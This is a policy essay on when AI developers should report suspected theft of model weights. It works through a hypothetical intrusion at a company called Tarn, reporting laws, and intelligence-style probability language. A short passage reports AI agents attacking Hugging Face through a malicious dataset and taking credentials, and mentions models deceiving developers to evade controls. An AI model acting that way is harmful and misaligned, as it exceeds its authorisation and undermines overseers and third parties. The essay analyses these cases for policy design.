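| RAISE Act (New York) | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | None without an injury |
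| SB 53 (California) | The same | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | None without an injury |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorized access to weights | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Day 4 to day 7 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Access, theft or a credible attempt | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Day 8 to day 11 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | Awareness, including a link suspected with reasonable likelihood | 5 days | Day 9 to day 24 |

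The two federal bills have early deadlines because they cover access. By day 1 Tarn knew that a stranger had been reading from the store where it keeps its finished models, and by day 4 it knew exactly which files he had opened. A lawyer could argue for day 4 because the day 1 facts did not show that the stranger had reached any weights, but probably could not argue for a later date.

By contrast, a rule that covered only the departure of the weights would have left Tarn's deadline open to dispute. On day 6, Tarn knew of a full copy on a staging server and 3.1 terabytes going out to a cloud provider, but it also had an innocent explanation for the traffic. Some sensible outsiders would conclude that the intruder had taken the weights, since he had gone to the trouble of staging them. Others would point out that the volume was normal for two nights of backups. The provider settled the question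 on day 19, when it revealed the second account, opened with a stolen card. With 72 hours to report, the deadline would have been day 9 on the first view and day 22 on the second.

Thirteen days is a long time if someone is using the model to look for flaws in hospital software. A developer that adopts reasonable belief as its policy could avoid the argument by tying its first confidential report to unauthorized access to the weights, which it can usually confirm or rule out from storage records within days. Access is less obviously the right trigger for a public warning, since an intruder may open a file without copying it.

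### Regulators and customers are not defenders

Breach laws mostly require notice to people whose position is quite different from that of the people who would have to guard against a stolen model. Someone whose personal data was stolen, for example, can change her password or freeze her credit, and the company usually has her address. When someone steals a model that is good at attacking software, the people at risk may never have dealt with the developer, and it has no list of them.

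The other reader is a regulator, and here the AI rules follow breach law closely. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new official in the Commerce Department, who would have to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could also ask to receive them.

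Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, but it would not have to inform a water company. Tarn could therefore comply with the bill fully and on time without any defenders outside government learning that something was wrong.

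A confidential report is still useful. An intelligence agency may have seen other signs of the theft that Tarn cannot, and a power company may take a government warning more seriously than an email from an AI developer it has never heard of. Secrecy also makes early reporting less damaging for the company. Unlike the AI bills, CIRCIA requires CISA to review each report for a continuing threat and, where it can, to quickly send technical warnings and protective measures to those who need them, without naming the victim. Any AI rule could include the same duty.

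The choice of agency may also matter. A competing House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the incidents it covers to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Fifteen days is slow, but CISA is part of that department and already has channels to infrastructure operators. A new office in Commerce would have to build its own channels or use CISA's.

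A standard designed for regulators may not suit defenders, whoever passes the warning on. A regulator can close the file on a mistaken report, which is partly why European regulators can promise that nobody will face a penalty for one, but a hospital that acts on a mistaken warning has already paid for extra shifts. Delay is also worse for the hospital, which may lose its chance to prepare, whereas a regulator loses little when a report arrives a week late. The first difference is a reason to set a higher threshold for defenders and the second is a reason to set a lower one, so the long record of breach law cannot show where that threshold should be.

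The report forms also require little detail. New York requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Tarn could provide all of this without revealing whether it thought theft was barely more likely than not or close to certain. A regulator can call Tarn to find out, but that isn't practical for a thousand hospitals and utilities that receive a forwarded notice.

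The standard is also hard to apply because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Lawyers and investigators have seen thousands of ordinary data breaches and have some idea of what usually follows when an intruder copies a database to a staging server. Hardly anyone has comparable experience with model weights, so two honest advisers could look at Tarn's evidence on day 6 and reach opposite conclusions. Tarn would prefer to hear that it can wait, because a mistaken warning would embarrass the company, while most of the harm from a late one would fall on other people.

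## The case for warning on suspicion

A developer that warns on suspicion can skip that argument, because it needs only specific signs that a theft may have happened and doesn't have to decide whether one probably did. Tarn had such signs on day 1 from the hijacked session. Under this policy, it would send a short notice within about a day, admit how little it knew, and supply details later.

### Why act on so little

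The main argument is that a mistaken warning is easier to undo than a theft. If Tarn warns people and then finds an innocent explanation, it can tell them so, and they lose whatever they spent in the meantime. If it stays quiet about a real theft, the thief gets a head start that a later warning can't undo.

Some precautions also take so little effort that they are worth taking almost regardless of how likely the theft is. A water utility would benefit from installing a planned update early, testing its backups, and checking that someone will answer the phone at the weekend, even if nobody had stolen anything. Suspicion alone probably can't justify paying for night shifts or disconnecting an old control system, which are much more expensive. The argument for warning on suspicion is therefore strongest when recipients are asked to do little.

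Finally, somebody else may hold the missing evidence. Tarn could see only its own end of the transfer. The cloud provider had records of the second account, an intelligence agency might have intercepted discussion of a stolen model, and another developer might have caught the same intruder a month earlier. None of them would know their information mattered until Tarn told them what it was looking for. Such evidence can disappear, as the contents of the second account did. If Tarn had asked the provider on day 4 to preserve everything arriving from Tarn's network, the two companies might have been able to determine whether the weights had left.

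### Reporting as a way to find out

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI make a similar argument about the law. They asked whether the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Those laws cover incidents that cause harm. They cover other incidents only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

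The public facts did not show whether the agents had met all of those conditions, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Officials would have needed details of the incident to determine whether the law entitled them to those details. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is meant to produce such information, so a law should not require anyone to have it before a report is due.

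A rule that applied only once weights had left a developer's network would have the same flaw. Agencies could help Tarn find out whether its weights had left, but Tarn would not have to notify them until it had established on its own that they had.

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable even if it had hurt nobody. Under their approach, a law could cover many kinds of incident if it required only a brief report, and reserve more demanding disclosures for a narrower group. If a rapid report would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice that it has occurred, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with it or when officials ask. Tarn's first notice could be a single paragraph, which would hardly distract the people trying to lock the intruder out.

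Their proposal only partly supports early warning. It concerns reports to governments. They think many incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, could be reported on more relaxed deadlines, and they set no standard of evidence for deciding that a model theft has happened. But they do want governments to be able to pass what they learn to vulnerable companies, because a report that stays inside an agency with little authority brings most of the burdens of reporting and few of the benefits.

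### What Hugging Face told its users

Hugging Face, the victim of that attack, had already issued an early notice. SC Media dates the intrusion to the weekend of 11 July, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared the following Thursday. The company knew that the agent had got in through a malicious dataset, reached a limited set of internal datasets, and obtained several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models and had checked that its published software was clean.

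It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data, and it did not know which AI model had powered the attack. It asked users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let software log in to an account), review recent account activity, and get in touch if they thought the attack had affected them. Most users could complete these steps in minutes.

The notice carried little risk of tipping off the intruder, because Hugging Face had already closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Much like Tarn on day 4, the company knew there had been an intrusion but not how far it had gone. Another company, OpenAI, did have the missing fact, and later identified the agents as its own. But OpenAI might have made the connection without a public notice, so the case is weaker evidence that publishing brings such facts out.

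The precautions were also unusually effective for the little effort they took, because replacing a token makes the stolen one useless. A hospital has no way to make a stolen model useless, so easy precautions would reduce the danger without removing it.

### Rules that cover suspected incidents

In April, Senator Jim Banks asked AI companies what they would do if they suspected a theft. On 29 September 2026, he and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the bill would require large Pentagon suppliers to report known or suspected material incidents affecting the security of their models, including unauthorized access, theft and exfiltration. It would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts involving AI, and that either have spent at least $1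 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has.

The bill has a low threshold but a slow default timetable. According to The Vanguard USA, suppliers would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. The deadline would be 72 hours only for an acute national security risk. Tarn's investigation took 80 days, so Tarn could have closed the case before its next certification was due. The theft of a model that is good at finding software flaws ought to count as an acute risk, but Tarn would have had to decide whether a suspected theft did too.

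Suspicion is a natural standard for a bill about insiders, because odd behaviour may be an employer's only evidence when the thief has legitimate access. In an October letter to the Pentagon, reported in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks warned that a malicious insider could steal model weights. But a report based on suspicion can accuse the wrong person. On day 0, the only name in Tarn's records belonged to an engineer who was asleep. An early notice should describe what an account did and omit its owner's name unless investigators need it.

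Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require faster notice. A company that supplies a frontier model to the Defense Department would have 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, and the definition of an incident includes "credible evidence indicating attempts" to steal or gain access to weights. The report would cover only what the company knew at the time, including the "actual or suspected means" of the compromise, and the company would send updates later. Tarn's report would have been due on day 4 if the hijacked session counted as credible evidence of an attempt. The department would pass it to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command, which are more likely than most to have seen other signs of the same thief.

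The bill also shows how broad such a rule can be. Its clause on attempts also covers "material vulnerabilities", so Tarn might have to report a security flaw in its registry that no intruder had ever used. Another clause allows seven days to report much the same kind of flaw. The Defense Department would have to publish examples of reportable incidents, which might clear this up. Like the House bills, both Senate bills will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

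The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for important industries, requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Under the article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, the organisation must also indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects that an unlawful or malicious act caused the incident. That suspicion concerns only the cause, so the rule does not apply when an organisation merely suspects that an incident has occurred.

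The European Commission (2024) has defined when that awareness begins for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital providers. A provider that notices a suspicious event must assess it in good time. The 24 hours start once this initial assessment has given the provider "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had asked for nearly the same starting point in *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024). It also wanted reporting to focus on confirmed malicious actions, whereas the early warning can include suspected ones.

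The definition of "significant" makes the rule stricter than this suggests. An incident qualifies if it "has caused or is capable of causing" the exfiltration of trade secrets, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. Secret model weights would almost certainly be trade secrets. A provider must therefore warn once it is reasonably certain that such an incident took place, even if it is not certain that anything left its network. If the rule covered Tarn, its early warning would be due on day 2, or on day 5 if the clock started only when staff found that the intruder had opened the weight files. A fuller notification would follow at 72 hours and a final report after a month, according to *Incident reporting*, a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

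In practice this works much like a rule triggered by access to the weights. However, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers* does not list AI developers among the covered providers, although a developer that also sold cloud services might be covered.

### "Credible and specific"

Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in July 2015, applies when an American intelligence agency obtains "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. It does not have to think the attack is likely.

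A senior officer reviews whether the information is credible and specific, so that the agency can give "a meaningful warning". A different officer should decide whether to waive the duty, for instance because the victim already knows, because a warning would unduly endanger a source, or because there is no reasonable way to reach the victim. If no such reason applies and the agency is unsure whether the information meets the threshold, it should warn. When there is no time to consult anyone, it may warn the victim first and notify the FBI or CIA within five days. It must record its reasons whenever it decides not to warn.

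A spy agency has more to lose from a careless warning than Tarn does, since the warning could expose an informant. To reduce this risk, ODNI has agencies prepare a version of the warning that leaves out sources and methods, and allows anonymous delivery if nothing else would protect them. Tarn could likewise tell defenders which model was at risk and what to do about it without revealing which of its monitors had detected the intruder.

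The directive covers physical harm to particular people or places. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a blog post written when the directive came out, asked whether an agency would also have to warn a company such as Sony about a major hack. The post argued that it might, because the National Security Agency had secretly interpreted "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property. Even on that reading, the directive fits model theft poorly, because the thief may not have chosen a victim yet. Tarn could have credible and specific information about what was stolen but none about whom the thief would attack. The requirement that a warning be meaningful is more useful here, because it raises the question of whether the recipients could act on the warning.

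### Where suspicion starts

A large developer sees security alerts every day, and it can't warn people about all of them. If Tarn's registry monitor raised four alerts a month and each led to a warning, defenders would receive 48 warnings a year, nearly all about forgotten scheduled jobs, and would soon stop reading them. Penalties for staying silent could lead to even more needless warnings, just as they have led banks to over-report suspicious payments.

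Tarn's first two days suggest a workable floor. A sign should count as specific suspicion if staff have ruled out the usual innocent explanations and it involves the weights themselves, a system that holds them, or a route out of such a system. The day 0 alert involved the registry, but nobody had yet checked whether a scheduled job had caused it. On day 1, the discovery of the hijacked session ruled out a scheduled job, so the evidence was above the floor.

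Staff should apply this test to all the evidence together. The traffic that left the staging server was within the normal range for backups, and it was suspicious only because Tarn had already found a full copy of the weights on that server. Hugging Face likewise detected its intruder by connecting several signals that its system had separated from "the daily noise".

If someone stole the password of a recruiter who had no access to the registry, Tarn would have an intrusion but no reason yet to suspect a theft of weights. A stranger who claimed online to be selling Tarn's model would probably be a fraud, unless he could show something that outsiders don't know, such as the exact sizes of the weight files. If an employee copied those files to a personal drive, the case would be above the floor even though nobody had broken in.

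A developer could stay below this floor forever by never finishing its checks, so the checks need a deadline. Twenty-four hours seems reasonable, since finding the owner of a scheduled job should take only a few phone calls. If nobody can explain a large read of the weight files by then, the developer should treat it as suspicious. A developer with poor records would have to send more notices under this rule, which would give it a reason to keep better records.

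Tarn's notice on day 1 should go in confidence to people who can search for the missing evidence, such as a government agency, its cloud provider and other developers. A public notice could tip off the intruder. Hospitals and utilities could do little with it, because Tarn did not yet know which models the intruder had opened, and a model that is good at biology calls for different precautions from one that finds flaws in software. By day 4 Tarn knew that the intruder had copied its best model and what that model could do, so it could have sent defenders a warning they could use.

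With that warning, they would still have had to guess how likely the theft was. Tarn would have called the theft "suspected" on day 4, when the only copy it had found was on its own server, and it could have used the same word on day 19, after the provider told it about the second account. A utility that had brought forward its updates after the first warning would not have known from the second whether to start paying for night shifts.

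## The case for warnings that state their own confidence

With graded notification, that utility would not have had to guess, because each warning would have stated a probability. Graded notification also lets a developer set several thresholds instead of one. The developer reports a weak suspicion only to the few organisations that can help investigate. As the evidence gets stronger, it tells more people and asks them to take more expensive precautions.

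Tarn's version might look like this:

| Chance that the weights have left | Who hears | What Tarn asks them to do | When Tarn gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20%, or too early to estimate | A government agency, the cloud provider, other developers | Keep and search their records | Day 1 |
| 20% to 55% | Also software maintainers and the security teams of large hospitals and utilities | Take cheap precautions, such as installing planned updates early | Day 4 |
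| 55% to 95% | Also smaller operators, through agencies and industry groups | Take expensive precautions for a fixed period, such as night shifts | Day 19 |
| Over 95% | Also the public | Make lasting changes, such as replacing old systems | Never |

The percentages are examples, because the right ones depend on how burdensome each precaution is and how much harm it prevents. But the table suggests that the other three positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who wants to wait for proof may mainly be worried about the bottom row, and someone who wants to warn on suspicion may mainly care about the top one.

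The scheme works only if Tarn can state a probability and its readers understand it. Intelligence analysts have worked on both problems since the 1950s.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

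Tarn's staff could make the same mistake with "suspected". If the head of security thinks the chance of theft is 80% and the company's lawyer thinks it is 20%, both can sign the notice without realizing they disagree. They could avoid this by each writing down a probability before anyone drafts the text.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem by drawing up a chart. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided their evidence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The two grades below "chances about even" were "probably not", at around 30%, and "almost certainly not", at around 7%.

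Kent reserved "possible" for something important whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to use it without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". On day 1, Tarn knew that an intruder had been in the registry but had little basis for estimating the odds of theft, so it could have called the theft "possible" without a modifier.

The chart never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving ordinary language a bogus precision. Other parts of the government had their own meanings for the same words. Photo-interpreters said "probable" when Kent would have said "almost certain". According to *Write Right* (2005), an internal style column at the National Security Agency, the agency's reporters once used "possible" for about 20% and "probable" for about 80%.

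### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies now share an official list. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, has seven bands with two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
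| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. Their confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of their source material and on how well they understand the subject. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that in casual speech, someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl just means that a win is likely.

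Suppose two developers are each investigating a possible theft. The first thinks theft is likely, at 60%, but has low confidence in that estimate because it is relying on one odd transfer and still waiting for its cloud provider's records. It thinks those records are equally likely to move its estimate to 90% or to 30%. The second thinks theft is unlikely, at 30%, and has high confidence in that estimate because its logs are complete, outside investigators have reached the same figure, and there is nothing left to examine.

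A hospital should respond differently to these two warnings. After the first, it should favour precautions that it can drop within days, and be ready for the estimate to change a lot. After the second, it can decide once what a 30% chance justifies, since it will learn nothing by waiting. But low confidence doesn't make a theft less likely, so if the hospital has to decide tonight, it should treat the first theft as twice as probable as the second.

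ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so Tarn would have to define them itself. It might call its confidence low when it has a single clue or lacks the most important records, moderate when independent records agree but leave a gap, and high when the records are complete and outsiders have checked them.

A warning should also tell readers whether better evidence is on the way. On day 6, Tarn had low confidence and was still waiting for the provider's reply, so there was some reason to hold off on expensive measures. By day 80, nobody expected to fill the remaining gaps in the evidence, so there was no longer that reason to wait.

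Tarn's confidence depends partly on how much it can trust each clue. Military intelligence services grade clues with a letter and a number, a system often called the Admiralty code because it began in British naval intelligence. The letter grades the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source nobody can judge. The number grades the information, and Kent lists its meanings as confirmed by other sources (1), probably true (2), possibly true (3), doubtful (4), probably false (5) and impossible to judge (6).

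Tarn would give a grade of F6 to an online stranger's offer to sell its model. If the stranger quoted the exact sizes of the weight files, the grade might change to F3, even though Tarn still knew nothing about him. The cloud provider's report of a second account might rate B2, because the provider is usually reliable and the report is probably true. Grading the source and the information separately makes it harder to dismiss good information because of who supplied it, or to accept a weak claim because a respected company made it.

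### "Likely" in the September advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, uses this kind of language in its summary and again in its section on attribution. The agencies write that six Chinese companies distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that China's AI sector turned to the technique "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They state the extraction as fact and express uncertainty only about what the Chinese government knew.

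On ODNI's list, "likely" would mean 55% to 80%. But neither sentence gives a range or a confidence level, and readers can't be sure the list applies, because CISA is not an intelligence agency. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). To weigh that denial against the advisory, a reader would want to know whether "likely" was based on intercepted messages or inferred from the size of the campaigns.

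The probability also made little difference to what AI companies should do, since they would look for suspicious accounts and share information about them whether or not Beijing knew. The agencies did vary some of their advice with the strength of the evidence. When a provider only suspects distillation, it can give the customer less detailed reasoning or quietly switch them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The advice for confirmed cases is separate but overlaps with this, since both include altering the model's answers. eSecurity Planet notes that heavy business use can look much like distillation, so a provider that acts on suspicion will sometimes give honest customers worse answers, though this harms them much less than closing their accounts would.

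### Three notices from Tarn

A notice can follow the structure of the intelligence standard, in which ODNI asks analysts to separate what they know from what they infer, explain why they are uncertain, name the evidence that would change their minds, and point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one. Tarn would send its first notice to defenders on day 4, once it had locked the intruder out.

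> This is notice 1, sent in confidence on day 4 to software maintainers and the security teams of large hospitals and utilities. An intruder took over an employee's login session and copied every weight file of our most capable model, which is good at finding flaws in software, to a server inside our network. The intruder no longer has access. We can't yet tell whether a copy left our network. We think there is about a 35% chance that one did (range 20% to 50%), but our confidence in this estimate is low because we haven't seen the network records. We ask that you install any outstanding security updates this week, test your backups, and make sure someone will answer the phone at the weekend. We are not asking you to add staff or disconnect anything. We will send the next update by the end of day 7, when we expect to have the network records.

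On day 7 Tarn would send the promised update. The network records were ambiguous, so Tarn might raise its estimate to 50% and leave its requests unchanged. The cloud provider's reply on day 19 would justify asking for more.

> This is notice 2, sent on day 19 to everyone who received notice 1 and, through government agencies and industry groups, to smaller operators. A week before the intrusion, someone used a stolen card to open an account with our cloud provider. That account received data from our network on the first night, and its owner has since emptied and closed it. The provider has no record of what the data was or how much arrived. We now think there is about a 75% chance that a copy left (range 60% to 85%), up from 50%, because we have no innocent explanation for the second account. Our confidence in this estimate is moderate because the provider's records support our own, but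 neither set shows what the account received. For the next 30 days, please keep someone on watch overnight and disconnect old systems that you can't update and can do without. If an attacker uses a flaw that you had never heard of, please tell us the date, the system and what happened. We will send the next update by day 33, or within 24 hours if our estimate changes substantially.

In the original story, the provider never found out how much data the account had received, so Tarn would have had no grounds to withdraw the warning. But suppose the provider found old billing records on day 30.

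> **Notice 3, day 30, to everyone who received notice 1 or 2:** We are withdrawing both notices. The second account received 40 gigabytes in total, about 2% of the size of the model. Everything else that left the server went to our own backup account. We still can't tell what was in the 40 gigabytes. We now think there is about a 3% chance that a full copy left (range 1% to 5%), down from 75%. Our confidence in this estimate is high because the billing records cover both accounts and the totals match our own count of the data sent. We ask that you end the night watches and reconnect any systems you took offline because of our warning, but keep the security updates. We don't plan another update, but we will write within 24 hours if we find evidence of a second route out.

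The first notice gives the probability as 35% instead of using the official word for it, "unlikely". Kent observed that a 30% chance of something serious deserves attention, but a reader who is told it is "unlikely" will probably relax. He also warned against combining two expressions of uncertainty. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" means about 56%, which is hardly ever what the writer intends. Each notice therefore gives one probability for one event.

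The third notice relies on positive evidence that the files stayed inside the company. Tarn could not have withdrawn its warning just because a month had passed without a copy turning up. When it closed the case on day 80, it should have sent defenders a last notice to tell them that the estimate was still near 75%, that no better evidence was coming, and which precautions they could now drop.

### How readers interpret the words

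Kent's chart came from what a few officials thought the words ought to mean. In a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people actually used them. He found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

The best-known experiments concern climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has its own list of probability terms, in which "very likely" means over 90% and "likely" means over 66%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the writers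 had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

One group of 65 saw only the sentences. Among them, 8% gave a range for "likely" that fell entirely within the official one, and 3% did so for "very likely". In another group of 67, who could open the official list at any time, the figures were only 16% and 6%. More than half of this second group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%, although the term officially means under 10%.

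The test was strict, because a reader who took "likely" to mean 60% to 95% counted as only partly consistent with the official meaning. Some of the sentences were also hard to follow, such as one calling it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But readers' best guesses were also often outside the official ranges, and they pulled the extreme terms towards the middle, reading "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. If hospital staff do the same, a strong warning in words alone will worry them too little, and a withdrawal that calls the theft "very unlikely" will leave them more worried than they need to be.

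Budescu and his colleagues also showed the remaining 91 volunteers a numerical range next to each term. They found that this improved understanding, and they recommend the format. Tarn's notices go a little further and use only numbers. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) recommend exploring the use of numbers wherever feasible, because research suggests that verbal probabilities communicate poorly.

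Another approach is to keep the words but change their official meanings to match how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used survey answers from more than 300 Americans to set new ranges for four IPCC terms. They checked the old and new ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers, with 162 to 217 people judging each term. Readers' best guesses fell within the official ranges 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia, even though readers had the official list in front of them. Their guesses fell within the new ranges 41% to 50% of the time.

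Some of that improvement was bound to happen, because the researchers had built the new ranges from ordinary usage and a wide range is easier to hit than a narrow one. One of their methods put "very likely" at 75% to 100%, compared with the IPCC's 90% and up. Even so, the best list matched readers' guesses only half the time. The same method put "likely" at 40% to 75%, so ordinary readers may use it for something with less than an even chance. A utility that read "the theft is likely" in a notice from Tarn could reasonably think Tarn was undecided.

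Ho and her colleagues then asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course to rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. They used the ratings to draw up new ranges for the phrases, which they checked against the judgments of 27 British analysts. Both groups put the phrases in the order that the official lists imply, and the researchers report that analysts understood the new ranges better than the official American or British ones. The samples were small, but the results suggest that professionals agree more readily on the order of the phrases than on the probability each one stands for.

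The two governments' lists also differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20% to 45% to the American National Intelligence Council and 15% to 20% to Britain's Defence Intelligence. "Very likely" meant 80% to 95% on the American list and 75% to 85% on the British one, which had no term for 85% to 90%. Software maintainers and hospitals in many countries might need Tarn's warning, so Tarn could not count on them to share an official vocabulary, even if each had studied one.

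### Hedging, lost qualifiers and false precision

Critics could object that a company will use probabilities to protect itself. If Tarn puts the chance of theft at 35%, nobody can prove it wrong, whatever happens next. Kent saw the same temptation in words such as "apparently" and "reportedly", which let analysts make a claim without taking responsibility for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that people may also be too hesitant because they want to avoid blame. ODNI's standard tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will comply.

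People can check a weather forecaster's percentages by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance. Tarn's estimates would be harder to check because it will have few suspected thefts, if it ever has another, and may never learn what happened in any of them. The graded scheme also gives Tarn a reason to lower its estimates. Above 55%, it would have to ask hospitals to pay for night shifts and would be embarrassed if no theft had happened, so 50% would be a convenient answer. The best safeguard is probably to give a government agency the underlying records and let it make its own estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, defenders should see both.

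The qualifier may also disappear as people pass the warning on. Help Net Security and eSecurity Planet both kept "likely" in their reports on the September advisory, which gives some reassurance, but they are specialist publications and were writing within days of the release. A hospital manager who hears about Tarn's notice from a colleague may hear only that someone has stolen a dangerous model. If Tarn later withdraws the warning, the manager may remember it as a false claim instead of a 35% chance, and trust the next notice less.

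Kent's office once had to produce tables about future weapons that rested largely on guesswork, so it printed a warning across them in red in case they became separated from the written caveats. Tarn could put the probability in the subject line and repeat it next to each request. It could also choose requests that make sense even if the number gets lost. "Install your planned updates this week" is good advice whether the chance of theft is 35% or zero, but "disconnect your old control systems" is not. A request that disruptive needs the number and an end date in the same sentence.

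The poets' complaint about bogus precision also applies to Tarn. Its 35% on day 4 did not come from a formula or a large set of similar cases, and another team with the same evidence might have arrived at 25% or 50%. If Tarn used a vague word instead, its staff would still have a rough probability in mind, and readers would have to guess what it was.

Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues have answered part of this objection. They took many numerical forecasts about world politics and rounded them into a few broad categories, much as an official word list would. The rounded forecasts were less accurate on average, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information. But those forecasters answered many questions and learned how most of them turned out. Nobody has had that kind of practice with stolen model weights, and Tarn's staff may not be able to tell 35% from 40%.

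The stated range partly solves the remaining problem by showing readers how rough the estimate is. Readers also rarely need an exact figure. If a utility would pay for night shifts at any chance above 20%, it would make the same decision whether Tarn's estimate should have been 30% or 40%.

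## How the costs set the threshold

A utility that pays for night shifts whenever the chance of theft exceeds 20% should be able to justify choosing 20% rather than 5% or 60%, based on what the shifts cost and how much harm they might prevent. Doctors decide when to treat patients in a similar way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and quick action matters. A doctor who sees a suspicious spot on a patient's lung will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. A developer can use the same reasoning to choose its notification threshold.

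### The formula

Suppose Tarn is choosing between warning defenders and staying silent, and p is the chance that someone has stolen its weights. If the theft is real, a warning prevents some harm but also has costs, such as the defenders' overtime. B is the net benefit, meaning the harm prevented minus those costs. If there was no theft, the warning prevents nothing, and C is the cost of the false alarm. On average, a warning therefore gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worth sending when the gain is larger than the loss, which works out as:

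p > C / (B + C)

If warning of a real theft does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of good to harm.

The same rule appears in signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to pick signals out of noise. Green and Swets set it out in a classic 1966 text. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of someone looking down a foggy street and deciding whether a person is approaching. She can be right (a hit or a correct rejection) or wrong (a miss or a false alarm), and each outcome has a value. She should say "yes" when the odds that someone is there are at least as high as a certain ratio. That ratio is how much better it is to be right than wrong when the street is empty, divided by how much better it is to be right than wrong when someone is there. For Tarn those two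 amounts are C and B. Odds of C to B equal a probability of C / (B + C).

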